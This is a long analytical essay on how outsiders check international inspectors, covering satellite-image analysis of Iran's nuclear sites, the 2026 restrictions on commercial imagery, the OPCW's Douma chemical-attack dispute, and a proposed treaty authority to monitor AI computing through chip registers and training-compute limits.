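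Iran has been the main case since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. Several research groups have since published analyses of satellite images, some much more cautious than others.

### What the IAEA could not inspect

Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day before the attacks, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Visits resumed in the autumn of 2025 but didn't include the bombed sites, Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reported. They stopped on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked again.

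The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the Board dated 4 June, states that Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location. Since the February attacks, inspectors had visited only Bushehr, at the start of June. The agency believed that the 2025 attacks had affected seven facilities containing nuclear material, and Iran had not reported on the condition of any of them. Inspectors still didn't know the exact location of a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they had planned to visit on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began.

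The most worrying gap concerned 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg before the attacks, and the agency estimated the rest from Iran's declarations and the plants' operating records. At 60 per cent, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. As uranium hexafluoride, the compound used for enrichment, the stock would weigh roughly 650 kg without its containers, so a few lorries could move it.

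Two agency reports later, on 13 November, the position had barely changed. The report was restricted, but journalists had it the same day. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* said that inspectors had been to Bushehr again in September but to no other key facility. Grossi wrote that the agency couldn't conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material, which doesn't mean that Iran had diverted any. In September the Board had voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council.

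The IAEA was also using commercial satellite images. In February 2026 it told Iran it had seen regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to go in and check the stock, and Iran refused. It could see vehicles coming and going, but not whether they carried uranium.

### Six years of images of one mountain

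The same difficulty arises at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex two kilometres south of the Natanz enrichment plant. In 2020 Iran announced an underground centrifuge assembly plant near Natanz, to replace a workshop that saboteurs had probably destroyed. The IAEA has asked for information and access but has reportedly received no answer. Israeli intelligence later claimed that Iran had moved centrifuges and parts into the mountain in the autumn of 2025.

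Joseph Rodgers and Douglas Comstock examined the site in CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (September 2026). They started with six years of radar images from Sentinel-1, a public European satellite mission. A radar satellite sends pulses to the ground and records how strongly they return, so it works at night and through cloud. Flat desert reflects little and looks dark, while walls and graded roads look bright. By comparing images over time, the analysts could see where the surface had changed at five points on the site and along the roads between them.

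The analysts then checked ten-metre-resolution optical images from Sentinel-2 for bare soil, which digging exposes. But in 2026, the radar reflections became stronger along every road while the amount of bare soil fell. This suggested traffic, building materials or harder surfaces on ground that workers had already cleared, rather than new excavation.

The two sets of images gave a rough history. Heavy construction lasted from 2020 to April 2024, and a quieter period followed until January 2026. After that, the analysts found more road activity than at any earlier time but saw no matching change at the nearby Natanz plant.

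They turned to much sharper images only at this point, one taken by Airbus on 9 July and one by Satellogic on 9 August. These showed new concrete on the roads and around the tunnel entrances. Workers had also flattened or removed heaps of excavated rock. Rodgers and Comstock concluded that Iran had probably moved from digging tunnels to building inside them.

They wrote that their assessment "can neither refute nor substantiate" the Israeli claim. A lorry could have delivered centrifuges in 2025 without leaving a lasting trace on the ground. The new concrete would suit an assembly plant, an enrichment plant or workshops for making weapon parts, and they considered all three plausible.

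They doubted that Iran was already enriching uranium there, because construction was continuing and they saw neither tighter security inside the site nor vehicles unconnected with building work. This inference is weaker than the one about concrete, because two sharp images a month apart would miss most of the traffic. They acknowledge that somebody would need to study the site day by day.

They were also careful about depth. A level tunnel produces as much rock as a downward-sloping one of the same size, so the heaps of rock outside can't show how deep the tunnels go. Other analysts had relied partly on measurements of those heaps to put the tunnels 80 to 100 metres down.

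### From parked cars to a weapons programme

The Institute for Science and International Security publishes more often than CSIS and is readier to suggest what a site is for. Its readings of three sites mix observation and inference in different proportions:

| Site and date of images | What the institute saw | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Pickaxe Mountain, June 2026 | Vehicles on roads to the western tunnel entrances | Work inside the tunnels and at the entrances was continuing |
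| Taleghan 2, late 2025 to early 2026 | A new building, a long cylindrical object and later a concrete cover | The object might be a vessel for containing explosions, which weapons designers use in tests |
| Minzadehei, September and October 2026 | Cleared rubble, repairs to a hillside, and many cars and lorries | Iran might be trying to restore its ability to develop nuclear weapons |

Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026) quotes the institute's first, modest inference, that traffic suggests work in the tunnels. CSIS reached a similar conclusion with more evidence.

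In its analysis of Taleghan 2, which Israel had bombed in 2024, the institute acknowledged that such vessels can also be used in conventional weapons work. After Iran covered the building with concrete and earth, nobody could learn much more about the object from above.

The reading of Minzadehei depends most on information from outside the images. According to The Times of Israel's *Satellite photos show ‘significant’ renewed activity at Iranian nuclear site* (2026), the institute based its suggestion on "what is known about this compound". When the Israeli military bombed the site in March, it said that scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons there. The parked cars are good evidence that people had come back, but they don't help to show that Israel was right about what those people did, because anyone repairing an ordinary military site would also clear rubble and park cars.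 The institute wrote in its report that the activity "may be indicative" of weapons work, but on social media it announced the report as being about "an Iranian Nuclear Weapons Development Site".

The institute was more reserved about a tunnel complex near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. It traced construction there from December 2025 and said the purpose was unclear. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute said in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) that the location and tunnel entrances looked like those of missile bases.

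Analysts can also add a legal conclusion to what they observe. In June 2026 Iran agreed with the United States to keep "the current status quo of its nuclear program". FDD, a Washington think tank that campaigns for a hard line on Iran, called the construction at Pickaxe Mountain a violation in *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026). CSIS confirmed the construction but did not call it a violation. Whether it broke the agreement depends on what the two governments meant by "status quo" and on what is in the tunnels.

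### The argument over Parchin

Taleghan 2 is in the Parchin military complex near Tehran. There had already been a long argument about satellite images of the complex. In November 2011 the IAEA told its members it had information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber at Parchin in 2000 for explosive tests relevant to nuclear weapons. Member states had supplied much of the information, and outsiders could not examine it.

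The institute published an image in March 2012 of the building it believed held the chamber. The IAEA had recently asked to visit. The institute pointed out running water, demolished outbuildings and earth-moving in later images, and argued that Iran was probably cleaning up before inspectors arrived.

Robert Kelley, an American nuclear engineer who had led IAEA inspections in Iraq, disagreed. He argued that much of the earth-moving was too far from the building to remove traces of uranium, and that ground closer to it was undisturbed. He also doubted that the chamber the IAEA had described was suitable for the alleged tests. He criticized the agency as well as the institute, and thought the agency trusted intelligence from governments too much. The institute answered that the timing of the work was suspicious enough.

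Some evidence from the ground finally came in September 2015, when Iranian staff took samples in the building under IAEA monitoring. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, also went inside and saw no chamber. The samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anybody had used nuclear material there. But the IAEA rejected Iran's explanation that the building had stored chemicals, and reported that Iran's work at the site since February 2012 had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened.

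So the institute was right that the work mattered, even though nobody could prove why Iran had done it. Kelley's doubts about the chamber were never refuted, because inspectors never found it. Both sides had seen the same earth-moving in the images, and more images would probably not have settled the argument.

### Do such images test the IAEA?

These analysts were mostly watching Iran. Their work is relevant to assessing the IAEA only where someone can compare it with what the agency found, asked for or overlooked.

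In North Korea, outside analysts and the IAEA agree that a building at Yongbyon looks like a uranium enrichment plant. CSIS (2026) used satellite images from April to show that workers had finished the building, which has generators and cooling units. But the identification came from the IAEA, which has had no inspectors in the country since 2009. The agency also relies on satellite images there, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if either group had been inside the building.

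Outsiders may sometimes persuade the agency to look somewhere. In 2004 the institute published images of Parchin and suggested that Iran might be doing weapons research there. Inspectors visited parts of the complex twice in 2005 and saw nothing unusual in the buildings they entered. The agency had its own reasons for going, though, so the institute may only have added to the pressure. The more recent cases show even less sign that outsiders prompted the agency to act. The IAEA had itself asked about Pickaxe Mountain, and it cited its own analysis of images when it asked to enter the tunnels at Isfahan.

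In October 2026, Grossi said there were no signs that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the nuclear facilities damaged in the attacks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). The institute reported repairs at Minzadehei the same month, which may contradict him. But Minzadehei isn't among the 22 facilities Iran has declared, so if Grossi meant only those, he and the institute could both be right. If he meant any site with a suspected nuclear purpose, one of them had misread the evidence or hadn't seen it.

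Outsiders could check the IAEA more directly by comparing the dates in its reports with satellite images. The agency wrote to Iran about the traffic at Isfahan on 6 February 2026. An analyst with older images could find out when the traffic began, and so how long the agency took to raise it. A long gap would at least justify asking the secretariat for an explanation.

### Three thousand warheads

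The best-documented mistake by an outside analyst concerns the size of China's nuclear arsenal. Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official who taught at Georgetown University, spent about three years with his students studying the tunnels that protect China's nuclear missiles. They used satellite images, Chinese military journals, blogs and a television drama about soldiers. Chinese sources had already described about 5,000 km of tunnels. In 2011 Karber suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 warheads, when common estimates ran from 80 to 400.

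The tunnels were real, but their length was a poor guide to the number of warheads. A country with few missiles has good reason to build long tunnels, because an attacker can't tell where the missiles are inside them.

The sourcing for the figure of 3,000 was a worse problem. Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, traced the number through Chinese websites to a 1995 internet post. Karber's team had taken several web pages as confirming one another when the pages had copied the same text.

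Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists and others objected that China had never made enough nuclear material for 3,000 warheads. At roughly 4 kg of plutonium each, that many warheads would need about 12 tonnes, and independent estimates at the time were that China had about two. In 2020 the Pentagon put China's warhead stockpile in the low 200s.

These objections appeared within weeks of the first big newspaper story, but by then the study had already circulated among senior Pentagon officials and prompted a congressional hearing. The critics could work quickly because Karber's Chinese sources were online and estimates of China's plutonium were public. By contrast, correcting a mistake about a tunnel in Iran may require buying a satellite image, and in 2026 the sellers stopped supplying many of these images.

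### The months without pictures

Planet Labs, a Californian company whose images journalists and researchers widely use, began delaying its pictures of the Middle East by 96 hours soon after the war started on 28 February 2026. On 10 March it extended the delay to two weeks (Arana, 2026, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*). Vantor, the other big American supplier, was also restricting images.

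On 4 April Planet told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region. It said the US government had asked all satellite imagery companies to do this (Shakil, 2026). The restriction also covered images taken since 9 March. Planet expected it to last until the war ended, but would release pictures case by case for urgent needs or "in the public interest" (AFP, *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics*, 2026). Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own long-standing controls for times of conflict (The American Bazaar, 2026).

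The trade publication SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that Planet had restored its images of the region. But the restoration was apparently partial, and access remained restricted for much of the year, according to a November *New York Times* article by the satellite-image analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarises their article. Some images were available by the autumn. The institute used Vantor images from September and October for its report on Minzadehei, and Reuters distributed a Planet image of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September.

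On 2 December, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that companies were limiting access to images of the Middle East. It was repeating the *New York Times*, so it isn't evidence of a new restriction that month. Access at the end of the year is best described as partial.

The companies had a serious reason for caution, because recent images can help somebody choose a target or see whether a missile hit it. Planet's customers normally receive images within hours of a satellite passing overhead, which is soon enough for both uses. Planet had introduced its two-week delay to keep its images from helping attacks on the United States and its allies. American officials suspected that Iran was already using commercial images in this way.

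A delay addresses that worry better than an indefinite ban. A two-week-old picture is little use against a moving ship or aircraft, though it could still help someone aim at a building. Researchers studying construction that takes years can usually wait two weeks. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, also doubted that the ban worked, because Chinese and other suppliers soon offered images of the same places.

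The withheld images could also embarrass the US government. Early in the war, satellite images had shown more damage to American bases than the government had admitted. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy NGO, said in Space.com's *'It probably will start a precedent'* that the restriction seemed to affect the fighting less than what Americans could understand about the war.

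The US government can legally restrict satellite companies based in the country on national security or foreign policy grounds, and they need its licence to operate. It is also their largest customer, so a request may be enough. By November the House Intelligence Committee had asked for a plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. In this war, the government that asked them to withhold images had also bombed the nuclear sites that outsiders wanted to examine. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) lists the monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme among the work that suffered.

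The IAEA seems to have got commercial images sooner than the outside analysts who might challenge its findings. On 29 March, two days after the attack on Iran's heavy water plant, it saw severe damage there in commercial images, while Planet's ordinary customers faced the two-week delay. The agency must have had another supplier or better terms from Planet.

CSIS managed without Planet or Vantor by using images from Europe's public Sentinel satellites and buying others from Airbus and Satellogic. A group with less money could still download the Sentinel images and use them to follow the construction of a road at Pickaxe Mountain over several years, but their ten-metre resolution is too coarse to show the cars that the institute saw at Minzadehei.

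## What happens when outsiders dispute a finding? The Douma investigation

Satellite-image analysts rarely see what inspectors saw. Outsiders came much closer to seeing it after a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, because two OPCW inspectors disagreed with the official findings and internal documents became public. The dispute lasted for years, and the OPCW gave its fullest technical answers only near the end.

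### The attack and the first finding

In April 2018 Douma was the last rebel-held part of eastern Ghouta, an area outside Damascus that government forces had besieged for five years. On the evening of 7 April, during heavy bombardment, dozens of people died in an apartment block with a yellow gas cylinder on its roof. A similar cylinder lay on a bed in an empty flat about 400 metres away. The next morning, the rebels agreed to surrender. On 14 April the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites in response to the deaths, a week before OPCW inspectors reached the apartment block.

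The OPCW's fact-finding mission reached the block after 14 days and the flat after 18. The delay mattered because chlorine gas reacts away within hours. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Confirms Chlorine Use. It's Time to Assign Blame* raises the suspicion that Russia and Syria tried to impede the work.

On 1 March 2019 the mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. It thought the chemical was probably chlorine gas and that the cylinders were a "possible" source. It had no authority to name the attacker. Russia replied that the White Helmets had staged the attack, according to The National's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma* (2019).

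Members of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a small group of mostly British academics, soon criticised the mission's methods. Their *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* complained that the mission had considered no competing explanation, had interviewed new witnesses in October 2018 without explaining how it found them, and had merged all the testimony into a single account. At this stage the critics were working only from the published report.

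### Two inspectors and the leaks

On 13 May 2019 the Working Group published the summary of an "Engineering Assessment" of the two cylinders that was dated two days before the official report. Its author, the OPCW inspector Ian Henderson, thought people had more likely carried the cylinders into place than dropped them from an aircraft.

That October another former inspector, who called himself "Alex", spoke to a panel in Brussels organised by the Courage Foundation, which supports whistleblowers. The panel included José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, and the editor of WikiLeaks. It accepted Alex's account and announced that the OPCW had suppressed evidence, but the public could not yet check this. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* recounts that several weeks passed before any of the evidence came out, and that Alex's supporters on social media meanwhile treated his claims as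 established. WikiLeaks posted one email on 23 November, five more documents on 14 December, and others later that month.

The documents did reveal a real argument. In June 2018 "Alex" complained that an edited draft of the mission's interim report overstated the evidence by saying that chlorine had probably come from the cylinders. The OPCW left that claim out of the interim report it released in July, so his objection seems to have had some effect. A draft from that June, the OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), is now on the website of Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, where readers can compare it with the released version.

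Another email, from February 2019, told staff to take Henderson's assessment out of the OPCW's document registry and remove all traces of it. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, had already said that the assessment pointed towards who was responsible, which was outside the mission's mandate. This may explain why the mission left the assessment out of its report, but it is a poor reason to erase the record of it.

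Henderson took his case to an informal meeting of Security Council members in January 2020. A summary circulated by the United Nations (2020) records his view that by July 2018 the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had occurred. He said he was not a whistleblower and wanted science and engineering to settle the matter.

### An inquiry into the leak

The OPCW investigated how the documents had leaked, which is a different question from whether Henderson was right. Its Deputy Director-General led the inquiry with two outside investigators, Melono (2020) told member states in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*. They interviewed 29 people. Henderson and "Alex", apparently the inquiry's Inspectors A and B, refused to cooperate.

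The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) is most useful for judging what each inspector could have known. Inspector A was not formally a member of the mission, though he helped to measure one site and process the cylinders. He never saw the witness interviews, laboratory results or outside engineers' reports that arrived later. Inspector B stayed at the command post in Damascus because he hadn't completed the training for field work. He agreed in writing to the interim report and left in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis.

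These are good reasons to doubt that either man could judge the whole case, but they don't show that Henderson had miscalculated. A commentary on Antiwar.com, *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020), objected that the inquiry hadn't addressed the substance of the leaks. Arias told reporters that the two "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence", according to the Daily Herald (2020), but the OPCW hadn't yet published the evidence readers needed to judge for themselves.

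The inquiry found that Inspector A had engaged university professors against instructions, misled them about who was commissioning the work, and given them a USB drive with files in the OPCW's most sensitive category. It couldn't establish who had leaked his assessment. The inquiry called the breaches serious after noting that people had used the assessment to question the OPCW's "competence and credibility". It didn't identify any witness the leak had endangered.

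The Syrian Mission to the OPCW sent further questions about the inquiry in its *Note Verbal* (2020) and asked the OPCW to publish them.

### Did the cylinders fall from a helicopter?

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, which names those responsible for attacks in Syria, published the full technical reply to Henderson in January 2023. The OPCW (2023) concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and that chlorine from the one on the roof had killed 43 people.

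Much of the engineering dispute was about height. Without air resistance, an object that falls from height h lands at a speed of

v = √(2gh)

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The team's experts estimated that the cylinders had landed at roughly 50 to 60 metres per second. The formula gives slightly higher speeds than their simulations, which included air resistance:

| Drop height | Speed from the formula | Why this height matters |
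|---|---|---|
| 16 m | 18 m/s | Roughly the drop from the tallest building beside the flat |
| 140 m | 52 m/s | The team's minimum for the flat |
| 175 m | 59 m/s | Fits the damage at both buildings |
| 500 m | 99 m/s | The lowest drop Henderson considered |
| 1,000 m | 140 m/s | The cylinder would also have damaged the bedroom floor |

Henderson calculated that a cylinder dropped from 500 metres or more should have gone right through the apartment block's roof. It hadn't, so he inferred that someone had placed it in an existing hole. The team replied that he had given no reason for starting at 500 metres. His calculation is evidence against a high drop, but a drop from about 175 metres would leave roughly the damage that inspectors saw.

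He couldn't find any way for the cylinder in the flat to pass through the hole in the ceiling with its valve intact and end up on the bed. The hole was 166 cm long, while the cylinder and its metal frame had originally measured about 167.5 cm. The team's experts estimated that the impact had shortened them to about 150 cm, which would have let them fit through. How the cylinder reached the bed is harder to explain, because the bed wasn't under the hole. The experts suggested that the cylinder turned as it broke through, hit the floor slowly and bounced. They called this "conceivable", and the team added that any other resting place in the room would have been just as unlikely. This reasonably answers the objection that such a landing was impossible, but doesn't show that it happened.

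Russia also argued that Syrian helicopters didn't fly below 2,000 metres over towns, for fear of ground fire. In its own report on an earlier attack, the team had suggested that flying at about 4,000 metres would reduce the danger by day. The team replied that the Douma flights took place after sunset, and that pilots and military analysts considered flying at up to 1,000 metres feasible. Flight observers had counted at least 11 helicopters circling over Douma between 19:04 and 19:59.

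The alternative has larger problems. People would have had to carry two assemblies of almost 300 kg (if full) up several flights of stairs under shelling, and the team found no photograph, witness or drone image of anyone doing so. But outsiders still can't repeat the team's engineering analysis, because its report prints only selected results from almost 80,000 simulated falls. The three expert studies that the fact-finding mission commissioned in 2018 were also still unpublished.

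Nobody can examine the cylinders again either. Syria kept them and told the OPCW in July 2021 that an air strike had destroyed them.

### What could the samples show?

The leaked emails included complaints that many of the chlorine compounds were present at only a few parts per billion. Household bleach also adds chlorine to organic material, so critics argued that the mission couldn't tell a building hit by a gas attack from one that had been cleaned or doctored.

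For the 2023 report, a chemist new to the case looked for compounds that bleach is unlikely to make. Phenols, for example, can take up several chlorine atoms, each harder to add than the last. Bleach can add three, producing trichlorophenol, but according to the chemist, adding a fourth to make tetrachlorophenol requires concentrated chlorine gas. Laboratories found tetrachlorophenol in concrete from the apartment block, and on a pillow cover and in wall paint from the flat. It also occurs as an impurity in a wood preservative, but the laboratories found none of the preservative's main ingredient.

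A second marker came from conifer wood in both buildings, which contained trichlorophenol together with bornyl chloride. The chemist knew of no single chemical other than chlorine that would produce both. The team found the most heavily chlorinated phenols near the cylinder and weaker traces in the street, which was also consistent with a heavy gas spreading down from the roof. A control sample from 20 metres away had no reportable amount.

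This evidence is much stronger than what the 2019 report offered, and it would have been very hard to fake with bleach. It still has weak points. The concrete containing tetrachlorophenol came from a third party who had collected it the day after the attack, though the team says it reconstructed the sample's history until a laboratory received it in July. The inspectors' own concrete sample, from the edge of the crater, contained trichlorophenol, which bleach can also produce. The evidence from the flat doesn't depend on a third party, because inspectors took those samples themselves.

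Another difficulty with the wood marker is that scientists learned about it from this investigation. This helps the OPCW's case, because forgers could hardly have known to imitate the marker. But outsiders have no earlier literature to check it against, and the report's discussion of the samples gives no concentrations. An independent laboratory could at least expose conifer wood to bleach and to chlorine and compare the results.

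Some critics went further than Russia on this point. Russia wrote in 2019 that it didn't contest the finding that the cylinders might have contained chlorine. It disputed how they had got there.

### Why did so many people die so fast?

In June 2018 OPCW staff consulted toxicologists about the videos of the dead. According to leaked minutes, the specialists thought the signs didn't match chlorine, because heavy foaming at the mouth had apparently come on too quickly and people who smell chlorine usually try to get away from it. Critics pointed out that the final report didn't mention the meeting. In that report the mission said only that it couldn't link the symptoms to a specific chemical.

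For the 2023 report, a different toxicologist read anonymised accounts from 55 people and found them consistent with a sudden, very large dose. Chlorine can kill within minutes above 400 parts per million, and the team estimated the concentration in the building at 1,000 or more. Two computer models of the gas gave similar results. In one scenario, the gas cut off escape from the third floor after about 20 seconds and from the second floor after a minute. Some victims had probably climbed towards the gas, because residents had learned to leave basements and go upstairs in a chemical attack.

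This answers the objection about escape fairly well but doesn't fully settle the medical question. The fact-finding mission arrived too late to examine the bodies, and the team accepted that none of the symptoms was exclusive to chlorine. The signs it listed included constricted pupils, which doctors associate more with nerve agents. It attributed the victims' contorted limbs to seizures from lack of oxygen but didn't separately explain the pupils. Blood and environmental samples showed no evidence of a nerve agent. The report's section on symptoms doesn't discuss the 2018 consultation, so readers can't tell whether those specialists would have changed their minds.

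### The outsiders on each side

Within days of the attack, Bellingcat published a survey of videos and photographs, in which it counted at least 34 bodies in the apartment block. Bellingcat's *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* (2019) compared this material with the official findings. In June 2018, Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths in London, used similar footage to build a three-dimensional model of the building for the *New York Times*. The group used the model to match a grid pattern on the cylinder to wire mesh on the roof. The OPCW's experts later agreed that the mesh had probably caused the marks.

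Readers could check much of this because the footage was public. But most of the footage came from local activists and rescuers, and the OPCW used some of it too, so the agreement between these groups and the OPCW is less independent than it looks. No one could identify the gas from the footage.

The Working Group's best contribution was to publish Henderson's summary. Close readers could find the 500-metre assumption in it, although they couldn't rerun his simulations. Members of the group then suggested that the rebels had murdered the victims to stage the attack, which went far beyond what an engineer could infer from roof damage.

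Both sides had ties that readers should know about. Bellingcat has taken money from the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US government funds. The BBC reported in 2021 that Paul McKeigue, a leading member of the Working Group, had corresponded for months with somebody he believed to be a Russian agent, and had passed on information about an organisation that collects evidence of Syrian war crimes. That organisation had set up the exchange itself. The episode is a good reason not to trust the group with witnesses' names, though it doesn't affect Henderson's calculations.

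Leaked documents also misled people who supported the OPCW. In October 2020 Bellingcat published the text of a letter it believed Arias had sent to "Alex". The Grayzone, a website hostile to the OPCW's findings, then published the letter Arias actually sent, which lacked the passage Bellingcat relied on. Bellingcat had apparently received a draft.

### Would peer review have helped?

A scientific journal had to judge similar claims about an earlier attack. In April 2017 sarin, a nerve agent, killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Sheikhoun. A joint UN and OPCW investigation blamed the Syrian government and concluded that an aerial bomb had probably made the crater from which the sarin spread. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, and his co-authors used computer simulations to argue that a rocket with an explosive warhead could have made the crater instead.

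*Science & Global Security*, a peer-reviewed journal edited at Princeton, accepted the paper in 2019. Bellingcat then published a detailed criticism, objecting to the simulation and saying the paper ignored other evidence, including chemical impurities that linked the sarin to Syria's stockpile. The editors paused publication and later decided against it, citing problems with the journal's own review and revision process.

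The reviewers had accepted the paper, and outsiders who were not academics prompted the journal to reconsider it. The outcome satisfied few people. The editors hadn't said that the simulation was wrong, and the reviewers' reports stayed confidential, so Postol's supporters could attribute the decision to pressure. Publishing the paper alongside Bellingcat's criticism and a reply might have done more to settle the crater question. Even a perfect simulation could only have shown that a rocket could make such a hole. Determining what did make it also required evidence from the chemistry, the metal fragments and the flight records, which reviewers with expertise in modelling explosions may not have felt able to judge.

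### After the fall of Assad

In December 2024, the month the Assad government fell, two doctors and a nurse who had treated casualties in Douma told AFP that Syrian officials had pressured them to deny the chemical attack to investigators. Their account supports the OPCW's 2023 statement that medical staff and rescuers had faced threats. It also weakens the theory that the attack was staged, which had relied partly on Syrian medics who said publicly that there had been no gas.

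These accounts, too, come from people who had changed their story under a new government, and they do not explain how a cylinder ended up on a bed. Syrian air force records from Dumayr, the base from which the OPCW believes the helicopters flew, would be much better evidence. OPCW teams have been able to work in Syria since early 2025 with the new authorities' cooperation, so any surviving records may be easier to obtain.

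### What could the OPCW have published in 2019?

The engineering studies would have been the easiest place to start, because publishing the dimensions of the holes and cylinders, the assumed strength of the concrete and the range of drop heights would have put no witness in danger. If the mission had published its three studies in March 2019 with the experts' names removed, an outside engineer could have compared them with Henderson's summary that May and might have found the problem with his 500-metre minimum within weeks. The OPCW's detailed reply took more than three and a half years.

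Laboratory results would also have been fairly safe to release. A table of compounds, concentrations, sampling points and controls might have shown early whether the traces near the cylinders differed from background levels. It wouldn't have settled everything, because the team obtained some of its best chemical evidence only after 2019.

The team heard from 66 witnesses and avoided approaching people whom contact might endanger. Witness statements are hard to publish safely because removing names offers limited protection when the survivors of one building all know each other. A detail about a staircase or a dead relative may identify the speaker. The critics' complaint about merged testimony was reasonable, and the OPCW could have partly addressed it by explaining how it found its witnesses and where their accounts conflicted. A small group of outside reviewers could also have read the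 original statements in confidence.

The OPCW could also have published a short account of the internal disagreement, describing Henderson's calculation and the toxicologists' doubts without naming anyone, and explaining why the mission had reached a different view. Courts routinely publish dissenting opinions. The comparison is imperfect, because a government could press an inspector of its own nationality to dissent, and staff might argue less freely if they expected to read their arguments in public. The secretariat could reduce both risks by publishing technical reasons without names. The OPCW's confidentiality rules didn't keep the dissent private anyway. People outside the organisation chose which documents to release and when, and the OPCW's first official inquiry was into the leak.

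More openness probably wouldn't have changed Russia's position. When the team asked it for evidence in 2022, Russia replied that the team's mandate was unlawful and supplied none. At the UN Security Council meeting on the final report, *The situation in the Middle East* (2023), members argued over whether the team's coordinator should speak. But engineers, former inspectors and journalists had specific questions about roofs, wood and foam. In 2021 Bustani and several former OPCW officials signed a public appeal asking Arias to let all the Douma inspectors present their views. Arias could have arranged that in private, with no risk to any witness in Syria.

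## What would an AI compute authority do, and what could outsiders see without its help?

The OPCW had to decide what to publish about Douma under confidentiality rules that governments had agreed in the 1990s. The proposed international authority to monitor AI computing has no such rules yet, because no government has agreed to create it. The fullest proposal for it, a draft treaty, acknowledges that the political will is missing.

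The proposals focus on compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a complete treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to stop anyone building AI far smarter than humans until researchers know how to control it.

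Two earlier reports cover methods inspectors could use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for rival governments to check each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at the research organisation RAND, examines how inspectors could do this without exposing the models and data they check.

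### Why count chips?

Training an AI model takes algorithms, data and chips. Anyone can copy an algorithm, but advanced chips are expensive and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a leading model, and these use so much electricity that the largest data centres are hard to hide.

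Before training starts, a developer can also estimate how much compute, or arithmetic, it will take, although nobody can reliably predict what the new model will be able to do. Compute is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one step of arithmetic. Under the draft treaty, governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²² FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would have been banned.

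These limits would become less useful as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵), which is below even the level at which monitoring starts. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods. That restriction is more controversial, and inspectors couldn't enforce it by counting chips.

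### Registering, checking and searching

The authority's most basic task would be to keep a register of chips. Under the draft, any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to report the location, type, number and connections of these chips, with serial numbers where available, and would update the list every 90 days. The authority would also approve transfers, certify the destruction of broken chips and track new chips from the factory.

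Inspectors could confirm the register by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Scher and Thiergart also discuss chips that prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world. A signal takes time to travel, so a quick reply shows the chip is close to the server. But each chip would need a secret key to identify itself, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

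Checking what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre may legally run existing models, and the authority would have to distinguish this from training a banned one. For a training run between the two limits, the developer would show the authority its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

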